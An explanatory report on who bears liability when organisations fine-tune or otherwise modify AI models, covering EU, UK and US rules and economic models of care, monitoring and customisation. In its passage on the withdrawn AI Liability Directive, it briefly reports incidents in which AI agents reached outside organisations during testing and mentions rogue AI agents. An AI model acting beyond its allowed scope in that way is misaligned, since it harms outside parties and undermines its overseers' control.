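# Liability for further training of AI models and its effect on customisation and monitoring

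## What it means for responsibility to follow training

Liability for further training is the legal responsibility that an organisation may take on when it trains an existing AI model further and the model then causes harm. Most organisations that use AI (deployers) do not build their own models. They obtain a base model, which is the trained model that its original maker (the developer) supplies, and many then adapt it to their own work. If deployers are liable for a model because they helped shape it, they may customise and monitor their models more carefully, or they may stop customising and monitoring them.

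Suppose a hospital buys a model to draft discharge notes, which record what happened to a patient in hospital and what should happen next. The hospital fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a set of the hospital's own examples. One draft leaves out a blood thinner, and a doctor signs it. The patient goes home without the drug, has a stroke, and sues. Liability could fall on the hospital, which chose the training examples, the developer, which built the model, or the doctor, who signed the note.

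The lawsuit is hypothetical, but very similar software exists in Switzerland. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B, a model anyone can download, on past notes from the Cantonal Hospital Aarau: 1,028 for planned chemotherapy, 1,920 for acute coronary syndrome and 1,494 for low back pain. Nine physicians rated drafts on a scale from 9 to 45 without knowing which version had produced them. The fine-tuned model had a median score of 33, compared with 28 for the same model given only instructions. Four other doctors did no better than chance at telling the fine-tuned model's notes from human ones.

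A court could not learn from this how often such a note is wrong, because the nine raters agreed poorly with one another and the team measured invented facts only through their scores. A study at a Dutch academic hospital provides a rougher but more useful figure. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, reviewers read 292 pairs of summaries, rejected 3.1% of the AI-written ones and only partly trusted another 11.6%. A rejected summary does not mean that a patient was injured. The errors most likely to cause injury are the two that *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* singles out: omission, where the text lacks something that safe care requires, and hallucination, where it contains clinical information with no basis in the record. The missing blood thinner is an omission, which is harder to spot on a quick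 read because nothing on the page looks wrong.

The people involved disagree about who should pay. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Burn and colleagues, most of whom work at the hospital, would also leave ultimate responsibility with the treating physician. The American Medical Association does accept that its members have some responsibility. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the association's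 issue brief, which gives physicians, developers and deploying organisations distinct responsibilities.

None of these positions makes liability depend on whether the hospital trained the model. A rule that does is a transfer rule, which specifies the act that moves liability from the developer to the party that changed the model.

### How a model changes after release

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Further training is any training that changes the model's behaviour after the developer has released it. It happens in three main ways, which differ greatly in how much the developer knows and controls.

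In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the developer does the training on its own computers. The customer never holds the weights, and the host can in principle inspect the training data, test the tuned model and switch it off. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes such a service, in which customers supply examples of correct responses, but says the company is winding it down and has closed it to new users. Existing customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice that one customer quotes in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft, by contrast, extended fine-tuning of at least two older OpenAI models for current customers in February 2026. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) puts the number of customers using tuned versions in the hundreds.

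With downloadable weights, the deployer trains a copy on its own machines, as the Aarau team did so that patient data never left the building. The developer sees neither the data nor the finished model and cannot withdraw it. Some companies do much more than lightly adjust a model. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that Thomson Reuters takes an open-weight model, trains it further on the company's own data and then puts it through several more stages. The company had first tried simpler fine-tuning, which improved performance on the target tasks but made other abilities worse.

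A model that keeps learning while in use is never finished. Suppose the hospital's system retrains itself every night on the corrections doctors made that day. Nobody chooses the individual examples or approves each day's version. Unless the hospital keeps copies, the model that wrote the faulty note may no longer exist by the time of the trial.

Customisation is a wider term than further training, because a deployer can also adapt a model without changing its weights. One way is to write instructions. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, used structured templates to tell GPT-4 what a summary should contain. Another way is retrieval, where software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. If the deployer removes the instructions and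 documents, the base model is the same as it was before.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts anyone who modifies another's model as a "downstream developer", whether by fine-tuning or by scaffolding, the software built around a model to extend what it can do. On this definition, a deployer can become a developer without training the model further. Product liability law uses the term "substantial modification" for a change large enough to make whoever made it liable as a manufacturer.

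Where the line falls matters because the lighter methods are sometimes nearly as good as fine-tuning. In Aarau, the same model with four sample notes in its instructions had a median rating of 32, one point below the fine-tuned version, although automated comparisons with the doctors' own notes favoured fine-tuning by more. Judging by its physicians' ratings, a hospital that was liable for fine-tuning but not for instructions would lose little by switching. The software company C3 AI would lose a lot, since Lorica reports that retrieval alone passed 11 percent of the company's internal coding tests. Public training data does not include the company's proprietary system. With agents and tools, leading models passed about 60 percent but took roughly two minutes per answer.

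### The terms on which someone pays

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The hospital pays for the stroke even if it tested the model on ten thousand notes and a doctor read every draft. The patient must still prove that the missing drug caused the stroke.

Under fault-based liability, also called negligence, a party pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The hospital pays if it put the model into service without the checks that a careful hospital would have run. Fault therefore depends heavily on what each party could have known, which is a problem when a model has been trained further. Williams and colleagues point out that whoever modifies a model may lack the access or information to find the risks the change has created, while the original developer cannot predict every change that others will make. Each can argue,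 sometimes truthfully, that only the other could have seen the danger.

Presumed fault keeps the same standard but reverses the burden of proof, so the defendant has to show it was careful. The hospital loses unless it can produce its test results and review records. This makes a large difference to monitoring, which here means testing, logging and reviewing a model's behaviour in use and acting on the findings.

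Full joint liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of several responsible parties, who then divide it among themselves. For example, the patient recovers everything from the hospital, which then claims the developer's share from the developer. This suits cases where nobody can tell whose contribution caused the harm. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, calls this the "many hands" problem. A small change by one party in a supply chain can have large effects further along, which makes the harm hard to attribute to anyone.

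The last distinction is between care level, how carefully someone does a thing, and activity level, how much of it they do. For a hospital that uses a model to draft notes, care includes reading each draft before signing, while activity is the number of notes the model drafts. Courts are reasonably good at judging care but seldom try to judge activity. Suppose that even with proper review, one note in 10,000 causes harm worth €50,000, an expected €5 per note. Under fault-based liability, a careful hospital pays none of this, so it will use the model for any note where the time saved covers the running costs. Under strict liability, it pays €5 a note on average and stops using the model wherever the net saving is smaller than that. (A full calculation would also subtract the errors that tired doctors make without AI.) Strict liability therefore affects how much a deployer does as well as how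 carefully. If it reduces customisation, whether that is a good result depends on whether the lost customisation was worth its risks.

### The 2017 resolution

In 2017, well before the current generation of models, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* linked a trainer's responsibility to the amount of training. Paragraph 56 states that liability should be proportional to the instructions a robot actually received and to its autonomy, so that "the longer a robot's training, the greater the responsibility of its trainer" should be. The trainer's responsibility should also increase with the robot's learning capability or autonomy. Parliament warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills that depend strictly on the robot's own learning when identifying the person responsible for harm. It added that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human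 and not with the robot.

A draft put before the European Parliament in May 2016 used more human terms than the adopted text, referring to a robot's "education" and its "teacher". Unlike the adopted text, it gave other parties less responsibility as a robot became more autonomous. The draft would also have made strict liability the rule, whereas the adopted text let the European Commission choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which puts liability on whoever can reduce the risk.

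Paragraph 56 is much harder to apply as a transfer rule than it looks, although the idea that whoever does more of the training bears more of the responsibility is appealing. Length is a poor measure of influence if, as Brown warns, small changes can have large effects. The division between taught and self-learned skills is also incomplete. A model that omits drugs was taught to do so if the hospital's old notes often omitted them, and learned it by itself if the habit came from hurried corrections on the ward. But Thomson Reuters' early attempts made its models worse at things nobody was training them on, and that kind of loss fits neither category. The rule also creates a poor incentive, because a hospital that discovers the omissions and trains the model for another month to correct them has lengthened the training and so, on a literal reading, increased its own responsibility.

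The paragraph was never law. Under Article 225 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), the Parliament may ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. *Parliament's right of legislative initiative* (2020) confirms that such a request does not oblige the Commission to propose anything. The resolution's "smart robot" must also have at least some physical body, so a program that drafts letters would fall outside the definition anyway. The paragraph is a statement of principle that is useful for testing other rules.

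### What a deployer might do

A deployer that knows it will be held responsible for a model it has trained can respond by customising less. The hospital could go back to giving the base model instructions, or give up on automatic drafting. This response worries people who fear for innovation, and Williams and colleagues note that regulation can burden smaller actors disproportionately. Customising less may also leave patients worse off if the fine-tuned model was the safer one.

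The hospital can also keep customising the model and avoid monitoring its errors. Under a fault-based rule, a log showing that the model left drugs out of two in every hundred notes, and that the hospital kept using it, would be strong evidence for a patient who sues. A hospital that never counted the errors has no such log. Courts can treat the failure to count them as a fault in itself, but only if they learn of it.

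The deployer can instead customise and supervise the model better, by testing it before release, sampling its notes every week, and retraining or withdrawing it when its results get worse. Supporters of deployer liability hope for this response, but it requires that the hospital can see enough of the model to know what to test.

These responses are hard to tell apart in data. A fall in the number of fine-tuned models points to withdrawal, but a steady number is compatible with both blindness and diligence. Reported errors are an even less reliable guide, because they fall both when supervision improves and when people stop looking, and they may rise in the first months of an honest monitoring programme. Telling the responses apart requires a measure of harm that does not come from the deployer's own reports, or direct observation of how much checking goes on. The responses can also occur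 together. For example, a strict rule might drive out the careless hospitals and leave a few diligent ones, which would raise average supervision without making any hospital more careful.

Parents are the classic comparison because they, too, shape someone whose later conduct they cannot dictate, and may have to pay when that conduct injures a stranger. Parental liability ranges across legal systems from strict responsibility to ordinary negligence, so there are different rules to compare and some evidence of how they affect supervision. Unlike parents, those who further train a model can avoid liability by going back to the base model.

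## Where current law moves responsibility to the party that modifies a model

Whether a deployer escapes responsibility by going back to the base model depends on the kind of responsibility. A company owes regulatory duties, such as documenting and testing a model, to a public authority that can fine it, and owes damages to the person it has injured. European Union law covers these in separate legislation, with different tests for when a party that modifies a model becomes responsible, so the same hospital can be an ordinary user under one law and a manufacturer under the other.

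### The one-third threshold for models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the "provider", roughly the organisation that develops an AI product and markets it under its own name. Deployers have far fewer duties. The Act also has different rules for models and systems. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe models as mathematical objects and systems as the interfaces people use, so a chatbot is a system with a model inside it.

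The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most advanced models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP. A modifier meets the threshold when its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

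A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Take a base model with 10 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP
- Threshold, one third of that: 2 × 10^23 FLOP
- A hospital's fine-tuning on 2,000 notes of 3,000 tokens, three times over: 6 × 10^10 × (1.8 × 10^7) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP

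The hospital is below the threshold by a factor of about 185,000. It would need some 370 million notes to reach it.

Developers often keep the original figure secret. If the modifier cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The hospital's threshold would then be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixth of the true one but still 30,000 times the compute it used. The substitutes are based on the compute at which a model normally enters each class, so the modifier's limit is usually stricter when the developer withholds the figure.

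The European Commission made the threshold relative to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models, which take less compute to train on the same data. It accepts that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

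Only a party other than the original developer can become responsible for a model by modifying it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the original developer's further training, however extensive, results in the same model in law. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer may not count as the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

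A modifier that does cross the threshold has fairly light duties if the original model had no systemic risk. It must document its changes and have a copyright policy and a public summary for the data it added. If the original model did have systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties, including risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reporting. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. The original provider keeps its own duties, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both companies may need to comply.

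Nearly all modifiers fall below the threshold. For these cases, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds no rule on who must keep the modified model compliant, and infers that the original provider must, even though it did not make the change. The Act does not oblige the modifier to tell the provider anything, so Orrick advises providers to secure reports and audit rights by contract. Orrick's inference does not hold if the modifier releases the model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same exception to a company that puts its own name on a model for its staff, though the company could avoid this by choosing an invented name such as "UnicornGPT".

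It is also unclear whether many small modifications count together towards the threshold. Orrick recommends keeping a running total in case they do. Even then, the hospital whose model learns every night would take about 500 years to reach the threshold if it repeated the whole fine-tuning run described above each night.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. About three weeks later, it began asking companies how they were complying. These reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (interview in Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). All three develop their own models, so their cases will reveal little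 about how the Commission treats companies that modify other developers' models.

### Article 25 and high-risk systems

For systems, the relevant rule is Article 25 of the AI Act, which concerns uses the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

Under the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name or trademark on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, draft guidelines from May 2026 repeat these triggers. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.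 A later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies this to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's changes are likely to be substantial if it starts using the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. It is unclear whether the change is substantial if the retailer only retrains the system from time to time on the last twelve months of applications, although this may shift the results for different demographic groups. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's own settings may also shift those results, even though it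 involves no training.

In another of CERRE's examples, a company sends CVs to a general-purpose system with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has not trained the model or otherwise changed its weights, but it is now the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose. Going back to the base model would not change its status as provider.

Sources disagree about how little use is enough to make a deployer a provider. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company becomes a provider as soon as its human resources department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if staff check the results by hand. CERRE is less certain about employees who use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates, and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. Much of the difference is whether the software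 screens the candidates or only helps someone screen them, which can easily become unclear in practice.

Vendors have some influence over whether customers who retrain a system must reassess it, because vendors choose how many future changes the original conformity assessment covers. Even a planned update can affect other systems. In CERRE's hospital example, one vendor recalibrates a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, as its declared plan allows. Another vendor's ward alarm uses those scores to set its thresholds, so it may now perform worse, although nobody has modified it and the update was not a substantial modification.

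Article 25 transfers responsibility for a system much more clearly than the rules for models do. When the provider's role moves, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

These rules have no practical force yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment, which moves the start to 2 December 2027, and at 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which moves it to 2 August 2028. In June 2026 the Commission was still working on guidelines for substantial modification.

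Hacker and Holweg expect companies to arrange their roles and contracts to avoid becoming providers, and think they should. This is the legal form of the withdrawal response, but it is only a prediction and a recommendation, and there is no conduct under Article 25 to compare it with. The question may not arise for the hospital that drafts discharge notes, because its tool is probably not high-risk unless it counts as a medical device. If it does, fine-tuning could well be a substantial modification.

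### Damages under the new Product Liability Directive

The patient who had the stroke gains nothing directly from a fine paid to the Commission, but could seek compensation under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It imposes strict liability on manufacturers only for defective products, so the patient must prove that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury. Ordinary negligence and contract claims under national law also remain available.

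Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service on or after that date; older products stay under the 1985 directive. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely on the directive against a private company and must use existing national law. The new rules should differ little between countries, since states may be neither stricter nor more lenient except where the directive allows it.

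EU law now treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. The law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, name AI systems specifically and treat their providers as manufacturers. They exclude "information", such as the content of an e-book. If a defendant argues that a discharge note is information, the patient's better argument is that the defective product is the software that wrote the note.

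Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. Whether a change is substantial depends first on product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

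Whether a deployer that fine-tunes a model counts as its manufacturer can depend on which test a court uses. Hacker and Holweg want the two regimes to match, so that every new provider under the AI Act is a new manufacturer under the directive. Their own test considers both compute and risk, but if courts matched the regimes using the Commission's compute threshold alone, almost no deployer that fine-tunes a model would be a manufacturer. However, the Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act. Under the directive's own two conditions, the amount of compute is irrelevant, and fine-tuning on a few hundred badly chosen notes could be enough to make a deployer a manufacturer.

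Those conditions avoid one fault of the European Parliament's 2017 resolution, which tied responsibility to the length of training. Training that only corrects omissions does not increase the risk, so it should not make the hospital a manufacturer. The change may also not be substantial if the developer foresaw in its risk assessment that hospitals would fine-tune the model on their own notes.

A hospital may also be a manufacturer without modifying anyone's product, because the definition includes those who develop a product for their own use. A hospital that builds a drafting tool around an unmodified base model arguably does this. Public funding does not exempt it, since the recitals cover products made for publicly funded services. If courts accept this reading, a hospital that replaces fine-tuning with instructions could still be liable as a manufacturer.

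The original manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect was caused by software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause was within its control. A manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to a modification, or if it can supply updates.

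A developer that fine-tunes a model on its own computers at a customer's request therefore has a weak case for passing responsibility to the customer. The question is harder when the customer downloads the weights. The developer cannot update a copy on the customer's machines, but its licence may expressly permit modification, which, read literally, is authorisation. On the related question of connecting another component, however, the recitals do not treat merely making the connection technically possible, or failing to prohibit it, as consent. Courts will have to decide whether a general licence is closer to consent or to mere tolerance.

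Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, but the software's developer is not. The last commercial party in the chain then bears the whole liability, even if it did no training.

A modifier has its own defence if it can prove that the defect concerns a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This makes sense for a machine with a new motor and old brakes, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, and no separate part is responsible for mentioning blood thinners. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the base version and running the same cases through it. If the base model makes the same omission, the hospital has some evidence that its training was not the cause, though a court may still ask whether that amounts to an unaffected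 part. The developer can use the same test against the hospital. The rule therefore favours deployers that keep old versions and test results.

If both are liable, full joint liability applies, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

**Systems that go on learning.** In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to learn after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Learning can also amount to a substantial modification, in which case the law treats the product as new from that point and the ten-year limit on claims starts again. For the hospital that retrains its model every night, one night's corrections could in theory create a new product, even though nobody decided to release one. A substantial modification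 through learning could also bring an older model under the new directive.

**Effects on monitoring.** Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. Hiding a log of errors is therefore risky. But the duty covers only evidence the defendant has, so on its wording this presumption does not apply to a hospital that never kept a log, and hospitals still have some incentive to avoid monitoring for errors.

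A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, but the test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so it gains nothing by failing to check. States may remove this defence in some circumstances. A hospital that counts as a manufacturer and can still update its model is liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety, and it can hardly know which updates are needed without monitoring the model in use.

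As written, the directive therefore favours supervising a model over staying ignorant of how it behaves. It does not address the hospital that decides not to customise. Evidence of how the directive works in practice will take time, because the Commission's first evaluation is not due until December 2030.

Individuals can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. Pure financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

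The two EU regimes therefore cover different cases. The retailer that adapts its recruitment software may become a provider under the AI Act, but an applicant the software wrongly rejects has no claim under the directive. The hospital may have none of a provider's duties under the AI Act and still owe a stroke patient full compensation under the directive.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

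In 2022 the Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with some of these excluded harms. It would have kept fault-based liability under national law but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

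The European Parliament debated AI liability again in October 2026, and the parties supporting the Commission's president split over it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called withdrawing the directive a big mistake and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus for the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

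Kokalari's argument is a good reason to wait before adding more regulatory duties, but it is weaker on compensation because the Act's fines do not go to victims. The Product Liability Directive also does not cover the incidents behind the debate. In those incidents, AI agents reached outside organisations during testing, and the Directive does not hold a manufacturer liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. Even if it did, a hacked company could not claim, because only individuals can.

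The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, includes Axel Voss, a centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Commission has not made a new proposal in response to the debate. Reviving the 2022 text would not by itself settle who is responsible for a modified model, because liability under a fault-based rule depends on who was careless.

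### Britain and the United States

The new directive does not bind the United Kingdom, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older European rules. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on product liability in October 2026. Any change would need final recommendations and then legislation. For now, a British patient harmed by a fine-tuned model would probably have to show that someone was negligent.

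The closest US federal counterpart to the European rule is the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended purpose. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

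More recently, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties pressed in September 2026 for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses these systems. The liability they sought would also cover users who had not modified a model, but their push did not change anyone's liability. The senators argued that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents.

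In 2024, Colorado passed an act against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. The act's definition of a developer includes anyone who deliberately changes an AI system in a way that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so it creates regulatory duties but no right to damages.

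The Colorado act exempts deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the duties to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments, provided, among other conditions, that they do not train the system on their own data. A small employer that fine-tunes the system on its own records loses the exemption, even if the training makes the system fairer. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 and continued to argue about replacing it, so the 2024 text is a better guide to how such a rule can work than to a Colorado company's current duties.

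### The triggers compared

The rules differ most in which responsibilities they leave with the original developer. Whether they shift responsibility under the right conditions depends on who can foresee and prevent the harm.

| Rule and status | What moves responsibility | Consequence for the modifier | What the original developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models: in force, with non-binding guidelines | A significant change, indicated by more than a third of the original training compute | Provider's duties for the modification; full safety duties if the original model had systemic risk | Its duties for the original model and, by Orrick's inference, for modifications below the threshold |
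| AI Act, Article 25: high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Own branding, substantial modification, or a change to a high-risk purpose | Provider's duties for the high-risk system | A duty to assist the new provider, unless it had ruled out high-risk use |
| Product Liability Directive: due in national law by 9 December 2026 | Substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control | Strict liability for defects, except in parts the modification did not affect | Liability for defects present at release and for changes within its control |
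| AI LEAD Act: federal bill | Substantial modification or intentional misuse | Liability as a developer | Liability for its own defective design or failure to warn |
| Colorado's act: 2024 text, since postponed | A deliberate change that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination | Developer's regulatory duties, with no private claim for damages | Its own duties as a developer |

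## Economic models of a single deployer choosing whether to customise and monitor

Any rule that shifts liability changes what a deployer can expect to pay if it customises a model. Economists who study accident law usually predict the deployer's response by assuming that it compares the costs and benefits of each option, including the damages it expects to owe, and chooses the one that leaves it best off. The simplest economic models consider a single deployer that can afford any damages, and leave out insurance and the developer's incentives.

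### Care and activity

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the harm an accident does. The expected cost is then:

x + p(x)h

For a hospital that drafts discharge notes with AI, x might be the cost of having doctors check the drafts. More checking raises x but lowers p(x)h. The best level of care, x*, minimises the total, x + p(x)h.

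Under strict liability, the hospital pays for both care and any harm to patients, so it minimises its expected costs by choosing x*. Fault-based liability leads to the same level of care if courts require x*. A hospital that spends x* then owes nothing when a patient is harmed, so it has no reason to spend more. If it spent less, it would be liable, and its expected costs would be at least x* + p(x*)h, which is more than x*.

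The rules have different effects on activity, as Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed. Let z be the number of times someone does the risky thing and b(z) the benefit they get from it. Society's net gain is:

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

The gain is largest if people stop when the benefit of one more use just equals the cost of proper care plus the remaining expected harm, x* + p(x*)h. A strictly liable party stops there because it pays both amounts for each use. Under a fault-based rule, a careful party pays only x* per use, so it continues past that point. Shavell's example is a careful driver who goes out on a whim, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) consider an activity that is worth 100 to the person doing it, requires care costing 80, and leaves an expected harm of 30. The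 careful person gains 20 and goes ahead, while society loses 10.

Under strict liability, courts don't have to judge how much of an activity is reasonable, yet they mostly reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. If courts applied that requirement to AI, a risky practice would tend to escape strict liability once enough organisations had adopted it.

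Liability matters less if the potential victims are customers who can see the risk. In Shavell's 1980 model, diners who know each restaurant's risk of food poisoning avoid the risky ones, so restaurants take care even if they are never liable. If diners know only the average risk, a cleaner restaurant cannot charge more, so without liability it has no reason to be cleaner. Hospital patients are like the less informed diners, since they can hardly compare hospitals by the error rates of their drafting software.

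Shavell's driver causes no accidents by staying at home, but a deployer that decides against customising still uses the base model, which causes some accidents.

### One deployer under five rules

Suppose a deployer can use the base model as it is, customise it, or customise and monitor it. The numbers below are invented, and amounts are in thousands of euros a year. An accident causes harm of 1,000. Its probability is 2% with the base model, 3% with an unmonitored customised model, and 1% with a monitored one. Customising is worth 12 to the deployer, and monitoring costs 5.

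For society as a whole, the options compare as follows:

- Base model: −20
- Customised, unmonitored: 12 − 30 = −18
- Customised and monitored: 12 − 5 − 10 = −3

These totals leave out the value of the base model, which is the same in each case. Society does best if the deployer both customises and monitors. The deployer's choice depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for. The table gives the deployer's own gain or loss from each option under five rules, assuming for now that victims can always prove who harmed them.

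| Rule | Base model | Customised, unmonitored | Customised, monitored | What the deployer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer always pays | 0 | 12 | 7 | Customises without monitoring |
| Strict liability that moves on customising | 0 | −18 | −3 | Keeps the base model |
| Fault-based liability that moves on customising | 0 | −18 | 7 | Customises and monitors |
| Deployer strictly liable either way | −20 | −18 | −3 | Customises and monitors |
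| Deployer liable for added risk only | 0 | 2 | 7 | Customises and monitors |

If the developer always pays, monitoring costs the deployer 5 and saves it nothing. This is the case for giving deployers some liability.

If strict liability moves to the deployer as soon as it customises, the deployer keeps the base model, because even a well-monitored custom model would leave it 3 worse off. Society ends up at −20, when it could have had −3. The −20 is slightly worse than the −18 that results if the deployer is never liable.

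Under the fault-based rule, the deployer is negligent if it customises without monitoring. Courts in the United States often explain negligence with the Hand formula, named after a judge in a 1947 case. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi (2003), in *The Economics of Tort Law*, state it as B < PL, meaning that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the harm (L). Economists compare the cost of the precaution with the reduction in expected harm it brings. Monitoring costs 5 and reduces expected harm by 20, so a deployer that skips it is negligent. A deployer that monitors owes nothing, and the victims bear the remaining expected harm of 10 unless the developer is liable for it.

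### The jump at the threshold

The result in the second row is bad because the deployer pays nothing for accidents that the base model causes. This is the only difference from the fourth row, where the deployer customises and monitors. The deployer is strictly liable in both rows, and the gain or loss from customising is the same, so strict liability does not explain the bad result.

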